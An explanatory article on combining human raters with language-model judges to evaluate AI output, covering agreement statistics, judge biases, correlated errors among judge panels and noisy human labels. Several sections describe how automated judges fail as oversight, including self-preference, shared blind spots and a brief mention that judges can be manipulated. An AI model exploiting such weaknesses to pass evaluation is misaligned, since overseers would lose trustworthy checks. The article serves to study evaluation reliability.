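# Hybrid human and automated evaluation of AI output, and when it stops being adequate

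## What is hybrid evaluation, and how common is it?

Hybrid evaluation uses both people and automated judges to assess AI output, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary, a translation or a piece of code. A human rater scores the output or picks the better of two versions. An automated judge is an AI model, now nearly always a large language model, that does the same by following written instructions, usually a list of criteria (a rubric). Organisations combine the two because human raters are expensive and automated judges make mistakes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that use model judges on medical tasks. They call expert annotation the gold standard but also slow and costly, and they warn that model judges can invent facts or have the same flaws as the models they grade.

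Combining human and automated evaluation can stop being useful if the automated judge becomes so reliable that people add nothing to it, or if the work becomes so hard that people and the judge together can't tell good output from bad. People and the judge can agree often in either case, so it matters what agreement means and how evaluators measure it.

### One medical answer, three kinds of check

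*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit, run on 3,611 health questions in September 2026, that used every kind of evaluator relevant here. In one case, a parent asks Google whether she should call a doctor after her child has bumped their head. The advice in Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary that appears with the search results, is to keep the child awake.

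The simplest kind is a programmatic check, a test that code decides without judgment. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of an AI-written function that should return the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If it returns anything other than 5 for 15 and 20, it is wrong. Code can establish much less about a medical answer. It can check whether the answer cites anything or whether the cited page carries a date, but no such rule can settle whether the parent should keep the child awake. Agnoli and colleagues wrote a rule-based scorer that searched the pages behind each answer for author credentials, references, dates and funding statements. Even these simple checks needed some judgment, since the scorer and human coders disagreed on 16% of the 174 verdicts compared.

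An automated judge can do more. One model in the audit, a classifier called HallOumi, compared each sentence of an answer with the pages it cited and found that none of the pages supported the instruction to keep the child awake. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, graded each answer against criteria that physicians had written for that question. The questions and criteria both come from HealthBench, a public test set from OpenAI. Meeting the criterion "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" adds 7 points, while meeting "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose" subtracts 8. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, adds up their points and divides by the maximum available. If a rubric has criteria worth 7, 5 and −8, an answer that meets the first and last scores −1 out of 12.

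Unlike keyword matching, a language model can recognize when an answer meets a criterion in different words. But its score covers only what is in the rubric. If no physician wrote a criterion about keeping the child awake, an answer that gives that advice loses no points for it.

A human rater can notice what the rubric left out or object that a criterion doesn't fit the case, but how useful this is depends on the rater. The audit's coders read 100 sentences against their sources, and they agreed with HallOumi on the child's head injury. Agnoli and colleagues did not ask them to grade medical accuracy because they had no clinical expertise, and they could hardly have marked all 41,180 criteria by hand anyway. The audit's medical judgment came from the physicians who wrote the rubrics.

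Software teams divide the work in a similar way. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, recommends using code to check for failures that have a definite answer, a model to judge subjective ones, and human experts to check the model's judgments.

Whether that last arrangement counts as hybrid evaluation depends partly on the definition. Under a strict definition, the human ratings must affect the final result. They did in the audit. In 16 of the 19 cases where HallOumi and the coders disagreed, the coders found support that HallOumi had missed, and the published estimate that 56.7% of cited statements had support in their sources includes a correction for the classifier's errors. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a more wasteful practice, in which researchers collect human ratings to test the judge, report the agreement, and then discard the ratings.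 Surveys of practice rarely separate these two uses of human ratings, so adoption figures include both.

### Scores, comparisons and agreement

Human and automated evaluators usually either score a single answer or compare two answers and pick the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Six chatbots make 15 pairs per question, and 20 make 190. Scoring scales better but misses subtle differences, and the scores may shift when the judge model changes. Either method can also give the judge a reference answer. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20 with the ordinary prompt and 3 times out of 20 with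 a reference answer.

To test a judge, researchers need reference labels, the verdicts they treat as correct, which normally come from people. For the grader in the health audit, GPT-4.1, they came from physicians, and Agnoli and colleagues checked it against them on 3,000 examples. It matched the physicians slightly better than they matched one another, scoring 0.707 against 0.681 on macro-F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare verdicts the same weight as common ones. The physicians' disagreement means that the reference labels are fairly noisy, and that a different set of physicians would have produced somewhat different ones.

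The most obvious way to compare two evaluators is to count how often they give the same verdict. This can mislead badly when one verdict is much more common than the other. Take an invented case in which a physician and a judge each label 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician: safe | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Physician: unsafe | 8 | 2 | 10 |
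| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 answers out of 100, which sounds good. But the judge caught only two of the ten unsafe answers. Cohen's kappa exposes the problem by subtracting the agreement that two evaluators would reach by luck, given how often each of them uses each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Here, two evaluators who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would both say "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "unsafe" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. A judge that labelled every answer safe without reading it would have higher raw agreement, at 90%, but a kappa of zero.

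The rule-based scorer in the health audit also agreed with people 84% of the time, and its kappa was 0.68. Chance agreement must therefore have been close to 50%, as one expects when the two verdicts are about equally common. So a decent evaluator and a nearly useless one can have the same raw agreement. Kappa is for categorical verdicts. For numerical scores, as Li and colleagues note, researchers usually report a correlation instead, and for pairwise verdicts they report win rates.

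A score is valid if it measures the quality its users care about, which is separate from whether a judge and a rater agree. If both reward confident prose, they will agree, but a hospital still can't tell from their scores whether the advice is safe.

In the audit, for example, an answer's grounding, meaning how well its cited pages support it, had no relation to its medical accuracy under the physicians' rubrics. The grounding score therefore could not be used to judge accuracy, however closely HallOumi matched the human coders.

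### From word overlap to model judges

Automated scoring is older than language-model judges. Researchers in translation and summarisation have long used BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004), two formulas that count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. They are quick and always give the same result. They work poorly on open questions, because two good answers may have few words in common, while conflicting advice such as "keep the child awake" and "there is no need to keep the child awake" may share many. Researchers who wanted a trustworthy verdict on open-ended text therefore had to ask people, which took longer.

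A paper by Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from roleplay to coding. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers. A further 3,000 votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots.

In the best-known result, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the two answers were swapped. With those cases included, agreement on the opening questions was 66% between GPT-4 and people, and 63% between people. Random voting would give 50% agreement without those cases and 33% with them. Correcting for chance, as kappa does, turns the 85% into 0.70 and the 66%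 into about 0.49. GPT-4 was most dependable on easy comparisons, where a judge is least needed. Agreement was about 70% when the two chatbots were close in quality and nearly 100% when one was much better.

These numbers are dated because GPT-4 is now several generations old, and even the 2023 paper documented biases in its verdicts, such as favoring longer answers. But the argument that a judge is good enough if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other is still in use. The 2026 health audit justifies its use of GPT-4.1 in exactly this way.

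### Who uses both

Model judges spread quickly after that. In medicine, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found 49 studies that used them, of which one dated from 2023, 12 from 2024 and 36 from 2025–2026.

The broadest count, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), covers research on text generation. It collected 14,171 papers from four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025 and analysed the 3,334 on the most common text-generation tasks. Three language models read the papers and a fourth checked their work. Researchers then annotated 110 papers by hand, and agreed with the final result 95% of the time on whether a paper used a model judge and 90% of the time on whether it used human evaluation. Fewer than 1% of papers used a model judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. The share using human evaluation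 fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025. The automated metrics BLEU and ROUGE are still very widely used.

The data don't clearly show that model judges are replacing human raters. Yang and colleagues found that papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely to report human evaluation as papers without one, after adjusting for year, task and venue. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, 433 (nearly two thirds) also used human raters, but only 254 checked the judge's verdicts against human ones. The other 179 reported no comparison, although about three quarters of them had asked people and the judge about at least one of the same qualities. In a sample of 70 papers that the researchers read by hand, judges' ratings tracked human ratings moderately well on overall quality, but the typical correlation on fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower.

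Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied companies that run AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task over several steps using software tools. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, then narrowed the survey to 86 systems in production or in a pilot. Among those who answered the question on evaluation, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used a model judge and 42% used programmatic rules. Respondents could choose several methods, and 39% combined a judge with human checking. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also used human review, typically by sending the judge's less confident verdicts to experts and spot-checking the rest.

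These percentages are often quoted without their denominator, which is 31. Of those respondents, 23 relied on people and 16 used a judge. Twelve did both, so only about four used a judge with no human check. The margin of error on the main figures is about fifteen percentage points either way. The respondents came largely from events connected with Berkeley and from the researchers' own networks, and Pan and colleagues ask readers not to treat the numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence. "Human checking" here also includes an engineer approving an agent's suggestion before it is carried out, which is different from rating a sample of outputs against a rubric.

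LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a larger survey with 1,340 responses from November and December 2025, reports that 59.8% of organisations with an evaluation process use human review and 53.3% use model judges. LangChain sells evaluation software and has an interest in the result, and 63% of its respondents work in technology. Still, the two surveys had different sponsors and samples, and both put the use of model judges at just over half and human review somewhat higher. In LangChain's survey, 22.8% of respondents whose agents were already in production did no evaluation at all.

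Model judges were less common outside teams that build agents, at least in early 2025. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on other companies' language models, in fields such as healthcare, law and education. Seventeen collected feedback from users and 15 consulted domain experts. Twelve began with what they called vibe checks, trying the system out and seeing how it felt. Thirteen ran automated tests, but only three actively used a model judge, and another had rejected the idea because he could not trace how a judge reached its verdict. The interviews ended in May 2025, so the share using model judges has probably grown since.

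Seventeen of the 19 struggled to turn evaluation results into improvements, and the choice between people and automated judges was often not these teams' main difficulty. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues that her colleagues had chosen "groundedness" as their measure of quality because they objected to it least. When she asked what they would do if the score was 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would watch for trends.

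## How well do automated judges stand in for human raters?

Automated judges come closest to human raters when they are given the correct answer. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) gave 54 language models a set of questions, AI-written answers and reference answers, and asked them to score how well each answer matched its reference. Three experts scored the same 1,994 answers. The experts agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.801. Of the models, 27 agreed with the experts about that well, including four that agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with one another.

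The count of 27 human-like models depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. They counted a model as human-like if its kappa fell within one standard deviation of the experts' average, and they estimated that standard deviation from only three numbers, one for each pair of experts. A cutoff of half a standard deviation gives 18 models, and a cutoff of 1.96 gives 33. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, tracked the experts' scores most closely, while the chat version of GPT-5 came 33rd, so an organisation can't assume that the strongest chatbot is the best judge.

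Other tests with a known answer give similar or better results. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 graded exam answers against the correct whole number and agreed with an exact-match rule on 99.31% of 70,431 answers. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), an automated judge and a human annotator agreed on 98% to 100% of short factual answers. With a reference answer, the judge only has to recognise that "35" and "the answer is 35" match.

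Longer answers are harder to judge, even with a reference. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement between the judge and people on answers to legal questions that came with an official answer. The judge rejected an answer that people accepted 10.8% of the time, often because the answer was correct but not specific enough, and accepted one that people rejected only 0.9% of the time. People therefore passed 72.0% of the answers and the judge passed 62.1%, so relying on the judge would have understated the system's performance by about ten points.

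A detailed rubric can help a judge when there is more than one good answer. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* tested OpenAI's o3-mini on scoring clinical summaries with an established rubric. The model's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with those of human evaluators, where 1 is a perfect match, and each evaluation took 22 seconds.

The same judge can agree with human raters much more on one criterion than on another. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tests a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored its answers from 0 to 2 on groundedness and correctness. The judge had the retrieved passages to check groundedness against, and its kappa with the raters was 0.400. On correctness its kappa was 0.144, barely better than chance, and its average score was 1.44, compared with the raters' 1.24. The average groundedness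 scores differed by only 0.035 points, but this overstates the agreement because the judge and the raters often disagreed about individual answers.

### Order, length and repeated runs

A language model that compares two answers may prefer one partly because of where it appears. The model's output depends on everything in its prompt, including the order of the answers, so swapping them may change the verdict. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people less often when every pair was counted, partly because of such reversals and ties.

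Researchers now mostly work around position bias instead of measuring it, so its size in current judges is unclear. Han and colleagues ran each judge twice with the two answers in opposite orders and averaged the scores. This doubles the number of calls but cancels a steady preference for the first answer. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a test of a dental hygiene coach, avoids the problem by giving the judge one response at a time.

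Length is harder to deal with. A longer answer often covers more and deserves a higher score, so a judge that rewards only length will agree with people much of the time. It will fail on pairs where one answer is padded and the other is short and correct.

Automated judges are also inconsistent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, twice on the same 82 rubric judgments. The verdict changed on 11 of them, about one in eight, although the text, the rubric and the stated model stayed the same. An update to the model can move the scores further. People who want a higher score can also manipulate automated judges.

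### Scores that bunch together or spread apart

A judge can rank answers sensibly and still use a numerical scale quite differently from people. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tests 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts, with each response rated on its own and without a reference answer. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale and changed between runs. Most responses look good when a judge reads them alone, so good and very good ones get the same rating.

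Judges are too harsh on other material, such as essays by people learning English. When Rao and Callison-Burch had judges grade such essays, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each put no more than 4.2% of their grades in the top two levels, compared with 36.3% for human raters. The raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, such as how many grammar mistakes to allow a good learner, in which case a judge that applied the criteria literally would grade to a different standard.

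Severity like this can make the scores worthless. On a set of chatbot replies, the best of those three judges matched the human score exactly 54.6% of the time. A rule that ignored the replies and always predicted the same scores matched 60.0% of the time.

An automated judge can also exaggerate differences between the systems it scores. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) asked 47 business specialists to write 413 questions from cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover. Six models answered every question. Two specialists graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, marked it against the checklist and ranked it against the other five answers. This took more than 4,000 hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was not one of the six models, then did the same grading.

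By the usual standard the judge passed easily. Arnal and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Two specialists who graded the same answers reached between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on whether the rankings came from their stated preferences, the 1-to-5 scores or the checklist. The judge and an individual specialist reached between 0.47 and 0.51. The average scores, however, were quite different:

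| Model | Specialists' score (1–5) | Judge's score (1–5) | Checklist met, specialists | Checklist met, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

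The judge ranked the models in the same order as the specialists, but its gap between best and worst was 1.82 points, compared with their 1.10. On the checklist it was stricter than the specialists with all six models, and strictest with the weakest. This matters to anyone who uses a pass mark. EuroExec counts a question as solved only if its average score is at least 3, and Mistral Large's overall average was just above 3 with the specialists and well below 3 with the judge.

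Arnal and colleagues argue that the judge's high correlation is an artifact of its more spread-out scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scores doesn't change. Perhaps the judge is more consistent than a single specialist. If it ranks the generally stronger models first on nearly every question, it will stay close to average opinion and agree with each specialist more than two specialists with different tastes agree with each other. It would then be good at identifying which model is better overall but poor at identifying the questions on which a strong model failed. EuroExec tested only one judge, so the size of the exaggeration may differ for others.

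Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, found a similar pattern using interviews with mathematics teachers. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of what the speakers meant, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored them. Its average scores for each model broadly followed the human ratings but differed in size. On individual excerpts, it erred most often where the speaker's meaning was not literal. The researchers recommend using such a judge to screen out weak models, which seems right, though they had human ratings for only 60 of the 3,560 interpretations.

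### A clinical test in Rwanda

An overall score can hide what a judge does badly. A Rwandan study in *npj Digital Medicine* compared model judges with clinicians in rating 524 AI responses to health queries on 11 criteria. The best judge matched the clinicians on only four criteria, and no judge matched them on demographic bias. The automated ratings were about 75 times cheaper.

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, a related study from Rwanda, paid evaluators US$9.17 per assessment. The country has about 60,000 community health workers. If each of them asked an AI system one question every working day, checking the answers would cost over US$13 million a year even at a tenth of that rate. Applying the 75-fold saving to the full rate would bring the annual cost to under US$2 million, though this estimate mixes figures from two studies.

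Still, the saving may be smaller than the ratio suggests. If clinicians rate the other seven criteria, they still have to read every response, and reading is probably much of the work. A clinic could instead let the judge rate everything and accept worse ratings on those seven. The overall score might hardly change, but the clinic would lose its only reliable check for demographic bias.

### Material the judge hasn't seen

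An automated judge can miss some errors if it doesn't see the source material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked an AI system the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system found three passages and replied that they did not give enough information to determine the cost. The reply was cautious and well written, and a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

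Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge the source improved its accuracy more than switching to a better judge did. They tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, on whether statements had support in a source. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported statements a judge flags and the share of supported ones it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The best judge scored 0.587 without the source, while the worst scored 0.775 with it. In a related test, giving a judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of its ability to find errors.

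A reference answer is a poor substitute for the source when many answers are acceptable. For news summaries, giving the automated judge the article improved precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge presumably treated differences from the reference as mistakes. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

A judge's errors do more damage when a system acts on them. In one experiment, a model's answers met 84% of the user's constraints. After the model revised them using feedback from a judge that could not see the task, they met 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it feedback raised the original 84% to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of the failures raised it to 90%.

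Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, and interpret these results through a theory from cybernetics. They wrote down 83 predictions before the experiments and tested 81, of which 32 met the standard they had set. Most of the theory's numerical predictions failed, so their measurements deserve more weight than the theory.

### Questions the judge can't answer

A judge with no reference answer has to work out the right answer itself. If it gets the question wrong, it may reject a correct answer or accept one that makes the same mistake. *No Free Labels*, by Krumdick and colleagues, collected human verdicts on whether AI answers were correct, including answers to business questions such as how three methods of accounting for a stake in another company differ. It found that judges grade badly on questions they cannot answer themselves. Average agreement can hide this, because it will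 be high on a test with mostly easy questions.

Later work supports the advice to give judges a human-written reference answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without one tend to accept too many wrong answers. However, it also reports that judges with only a reference inherit its gaps. If the reference names two causes of a disease and an answer correctly gives a third, the judge may mark that answer wrong.

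This makes automated judges weakest on questions too hard for most raters, which is where people most want help. An expert has to write the reference answer, and if the question is hard enough, there may be no expert who can.

### Mistakes that judges share with the models they grade

Judges also tend to favour text that resembles their own. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* summarises earlier experiments in which models recognised and preferred their own output. Later experiments it describes linked this preference to how familiar the text was, as well as to which model family wrote it. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore not remove the bias.

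In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured a related effect with nine judges, 39 models and 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list of options, to measure its accuracy, and once in its own words, for a judge to mark right or wrong without a reference answer. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, overrated two of the models and gave the worse one the higher score. It accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, which had chosen the right option 41% of the time, and 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, which had chosen the right option 51% of the time.

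To test whether this went beyond favouring related models, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of how similar two models are. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so raw agreement would overstate their similarity. Their measure, CAPA, uses the same formula as kappa but defines chance agreement as the agreement expected between two models that have the same accuracy as the real ones and make mistakes independently.

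Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. They would both be right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8). They would both be wrong on 4%, and would pick the same wrong option on a third of those, or 1.3%. Chance agreement is then 65.3%. If the models actually give the same answer 80% of the time, CAPA is 14.7 / 34.7, or about 0.42, so they share many more mistakes than independent models would. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

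Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but after adjusting for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for all nine judges. They also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. If that continues, better judges will miss fewer errors overall, but a growing share of the errors they miss will also be missed by other judges.

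In September and October 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch found that automated judges of quite different designs shared errors. One of them, Jev, is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no reasoning. They took 84 verdicts on which Jev was wrong and most confident, and compared them with the verdicts of three language-model judges on the same items. The language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors 94.8% of the time.

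Some of these "errors" may be problems with the human labels. On items with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors came where the raters disagreed. But the judges also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous, which disagreement can't explain.

### Why a panel of judges may not help

The obvious remedy is to ask several judges and take a vote. If their mistakes were independent, this would work very well. Nine judges that were each wrong 20% of the time would produce a wrong majority on about 2% of items. When mistakes overlap, extra judges add much less, and a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

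effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

A panel of k judges is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The panel is therefore equivalent to k judges when ρ is 0 and to one when ρ is 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.391 for a panel of nine, which makes it equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, since the result can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6 here. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

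*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat higher figure, 3.51 effective judges out of ten. Even a unanimous vote from that panel carried only as much evidence as three or four independent judges would. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also pooled their judges, and the panel was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

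A panel can still correct faults that its members don't share. In *GPBam* (2026), three judges from different developers grade German law exams, and the final grade is the median of the three, which stops one unusually harsh or generous judge from deciding it. Panels also reduce random variation between runs. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which several small judges from different families agreed with human raters more than one large judge did. This fits the other results, because the average of several noisy judges can be more accurate than one judge and still be far less accurate than a panel of independent judges would be.

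Close agreement between model judges can be a reason to recheck their scores. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer from a Thai bar exam that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8, and three model judges scored 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave 1 objected that the candidate had left out the decisive section of the law. The models also identified the omission but treated it as a modest flaw. People can also disagree for poor reasons, but here the examiners' disagreement reflected a real dispute that a reader could not have seen from the models' scores.

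### AI peer reviews against human ones

The best-known evidence against this comes from academic peer review. Times Higher Education reports that Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard had Claude Opus write a matching review for each of 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to comment on drafts, so they were probably better than average. GPT-5.5, as judge, preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals then ranked ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. Wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the result, because the institute King directs invented rapidPeer and he said he had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing.

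The editors' verdict matters most, and it rests on ten pairs. If each of the three editors ranked all ten, they preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 verdicts, or 87%. Those verdicts are not independent, because three concern each pair. Treating the pairs as the sample gives a plausible range of roughly 55% to 97%, so the editors probably did prefer the AI reviews, but the margin could be slim or overwhelming.

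The automated judge's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. A rule that always picked the AI review would have agreed with the editors just as often. GPT-5.5 never judged the human review better, although the editors sometimes did. King and Worthington sensibly used a judge from a different company than the reviewer, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this is not enough to rule out a preference for similar text.

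Musgrave, a political scientist, raises the more basic objection that neither the editors nor GPT-5.5 saw the papers. They could tell whether a review was clear, thorough and courteous, but could not check whether its criticisms were correct. A review that invented a statistical error could have beaten one that found a real error and described it badly. Musgrave adds that King and Worthington ran no test to separate form from substance, such as having a model rewrite the human reviews in its own style without changing their content. He also objects to scoring reviews against a rubric, because a good reviewer often raises only the one problem that should decide whether a paper is accepted.

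In his reply, Musgrave admits that he developed his criticisms partly by having Claude Opus 5.5 review the paper, and that he found its review good. He also accepts that models know more of the literature than any one reviewer and read the last page as carefully as the first. But he disputes the claim that AI review now dominates human review. He seems to be right, because people's preference for a review is weak evidence of its validity when they haven't seen the paper.

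A larger study avoids some of these problems. *Prompt from new AI reviewer paper* (Costello, 2026), a mailing-list post, describes a working paper in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours evaluating human and AI reviews of 82 papers. GPT-5.2 was competitive with the top-rated reviewers in Nature's official peer review. The scientists averaged nearly six hours per paper, which should have been enough to check the criticisms against it. This is better evidence that a model can write an expert review, though writing one is a different task from giving a verdict that nobody checks. An editor can check each criticism and ignore the bad ones, so a model's review can be useful even if its scores would be a poor replacement for the editor's decision.

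## How reliable are the human ratings themselves?

Tests of automated judges usually treat the human ratings as correct, so errors in the ratings carry over into the test results. Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, while another fails it because anyone who relied on it could miss the deadline.

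Human ratings can go wrong in three ways. Suppose an answer leaves out a deadline, and one reviewer passes it while another fails it. The first reviewer may have overlooked the omission and might fail the same answer tomorrow, which is noise. Or both may have noticed it but disagree about whether a good answer needs a deadline, and more careful reviewing won't settle that. The third problem arises when the instructions mention only factual accuracy, so every reviewer passes the answer. This shared error is the hardest to notice because the reviewers agree.

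Hiring more reviewers averages out random errors in the ratings. When reviewers really disagree, adding more shows how opinion divides more precisely but doesn't settle the disagreement. It also doesn't correct errors that reviewers share. If people prefer longer answers whether or not they are correct, the ratings will still favor longer answers with a thousand reviewers.

*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, recommends recording disagreement on subjective questions, where it may reflect legitimate differences in outlook. On checkable questions with serious consequences, such as whether a patient can safely take a drug, it recommends sending disputed items to experts. Researchers often publish too little for readers to tell which kind of disagreement occurred. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers on long-form text generation. More than half did not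 report whether their reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disputes.

### Noisy raters and the standard for judges

The usual standard for an automated judge is that it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, and this gets easier to meet as the raters get worse. Suppose raters give the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two of them will agree on 68% of items (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%), and so will a rater and a judge that is also right 80% of the time. If the raters are right only 60% of the time, they agree on 52% of items, and a judge that is right 60% of the time meets the standard.

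In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues had GPT-5 score work that people had produced with chatbots, including humorous acronyms and messages to an employer. GPT-5's scores correlated with those of three human raters at 0.301, and the raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.298. GPT-5 agreed with the raters about as much as they agreed with each other, but agreement this weak is little evidence that its scores track quality.

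### How many raters are enough?

The usual remedy for noisy ratings is to collect three to five per item and keep the majority verdict. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is a good use of a fixed budget. The study used simulated ratings to compare many ways of dividing the same budget between rating more items and using more raters per item.

For each item, Pandita and colleagues' simulator draws the share of people who would give each verdict, using a distribution fitted to real ratings. It then draws individual verdicts for a group of raters and for two AI models. One model draws from the same shares as the raters, so it imitates them perfectly. The other draws from those shares mixed with random noise, so it is worse by construction. A reliable test should show which model is better. The researchers repeated each simulation 1,000 times and used the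 conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

They fitted the simulator to five datasets: one on toxic social media comments, one on the safety of chatbot conversations, one on offensive text with raters from 21 countries, and two on job-related tweets. Budgets ranged from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item. On every dataset, at least one way of comparing the models was reliable with 1,000 ratings or fewer, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten raters per item.

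How to divide the budget between items and raters depends on what the researcher wants to measure. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary by two members of the team, Korn and Welty (2026) advise using many items to measure how often a model matches the majority vote, and many raters per item to measure how well it reflects the spread of opinion.

When the number of ratings is fixed, comparing two models can be more reliable with one rater per comment than with several raters on fewer comments. Suppose 70% of people share the majority view on each comment, and a researcher can pay for 1,000 ratings. Model A gives the majority view on 80% of comments and model B on 70%. With one rater per comment, 30% of the labels are wrong, which shrinks the measured gap between the models from 10 points to 4. With five raters per comment, the majority label is right 84% of the time and the measured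 gap is 6.7 points. But the ratings now cover only 200 comments instead of 1,000, so the random error in the gap more than doubles, while the gap grows by only about 70%.

Suppose an evaluator wants the model that best reflects how opinion divides, and people split 70/30 on each comment. Model C gives each verdict as often as people do, while model D always gives the majority verdict, so C is better. With one rater per comment, however, D matches the rater 70% of the time and C only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Adding more comments would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong model. With 20 raters per comment and 20 responses from each model, C's split is typically about 12 points away from the raters' split, and D's is 30 points away.

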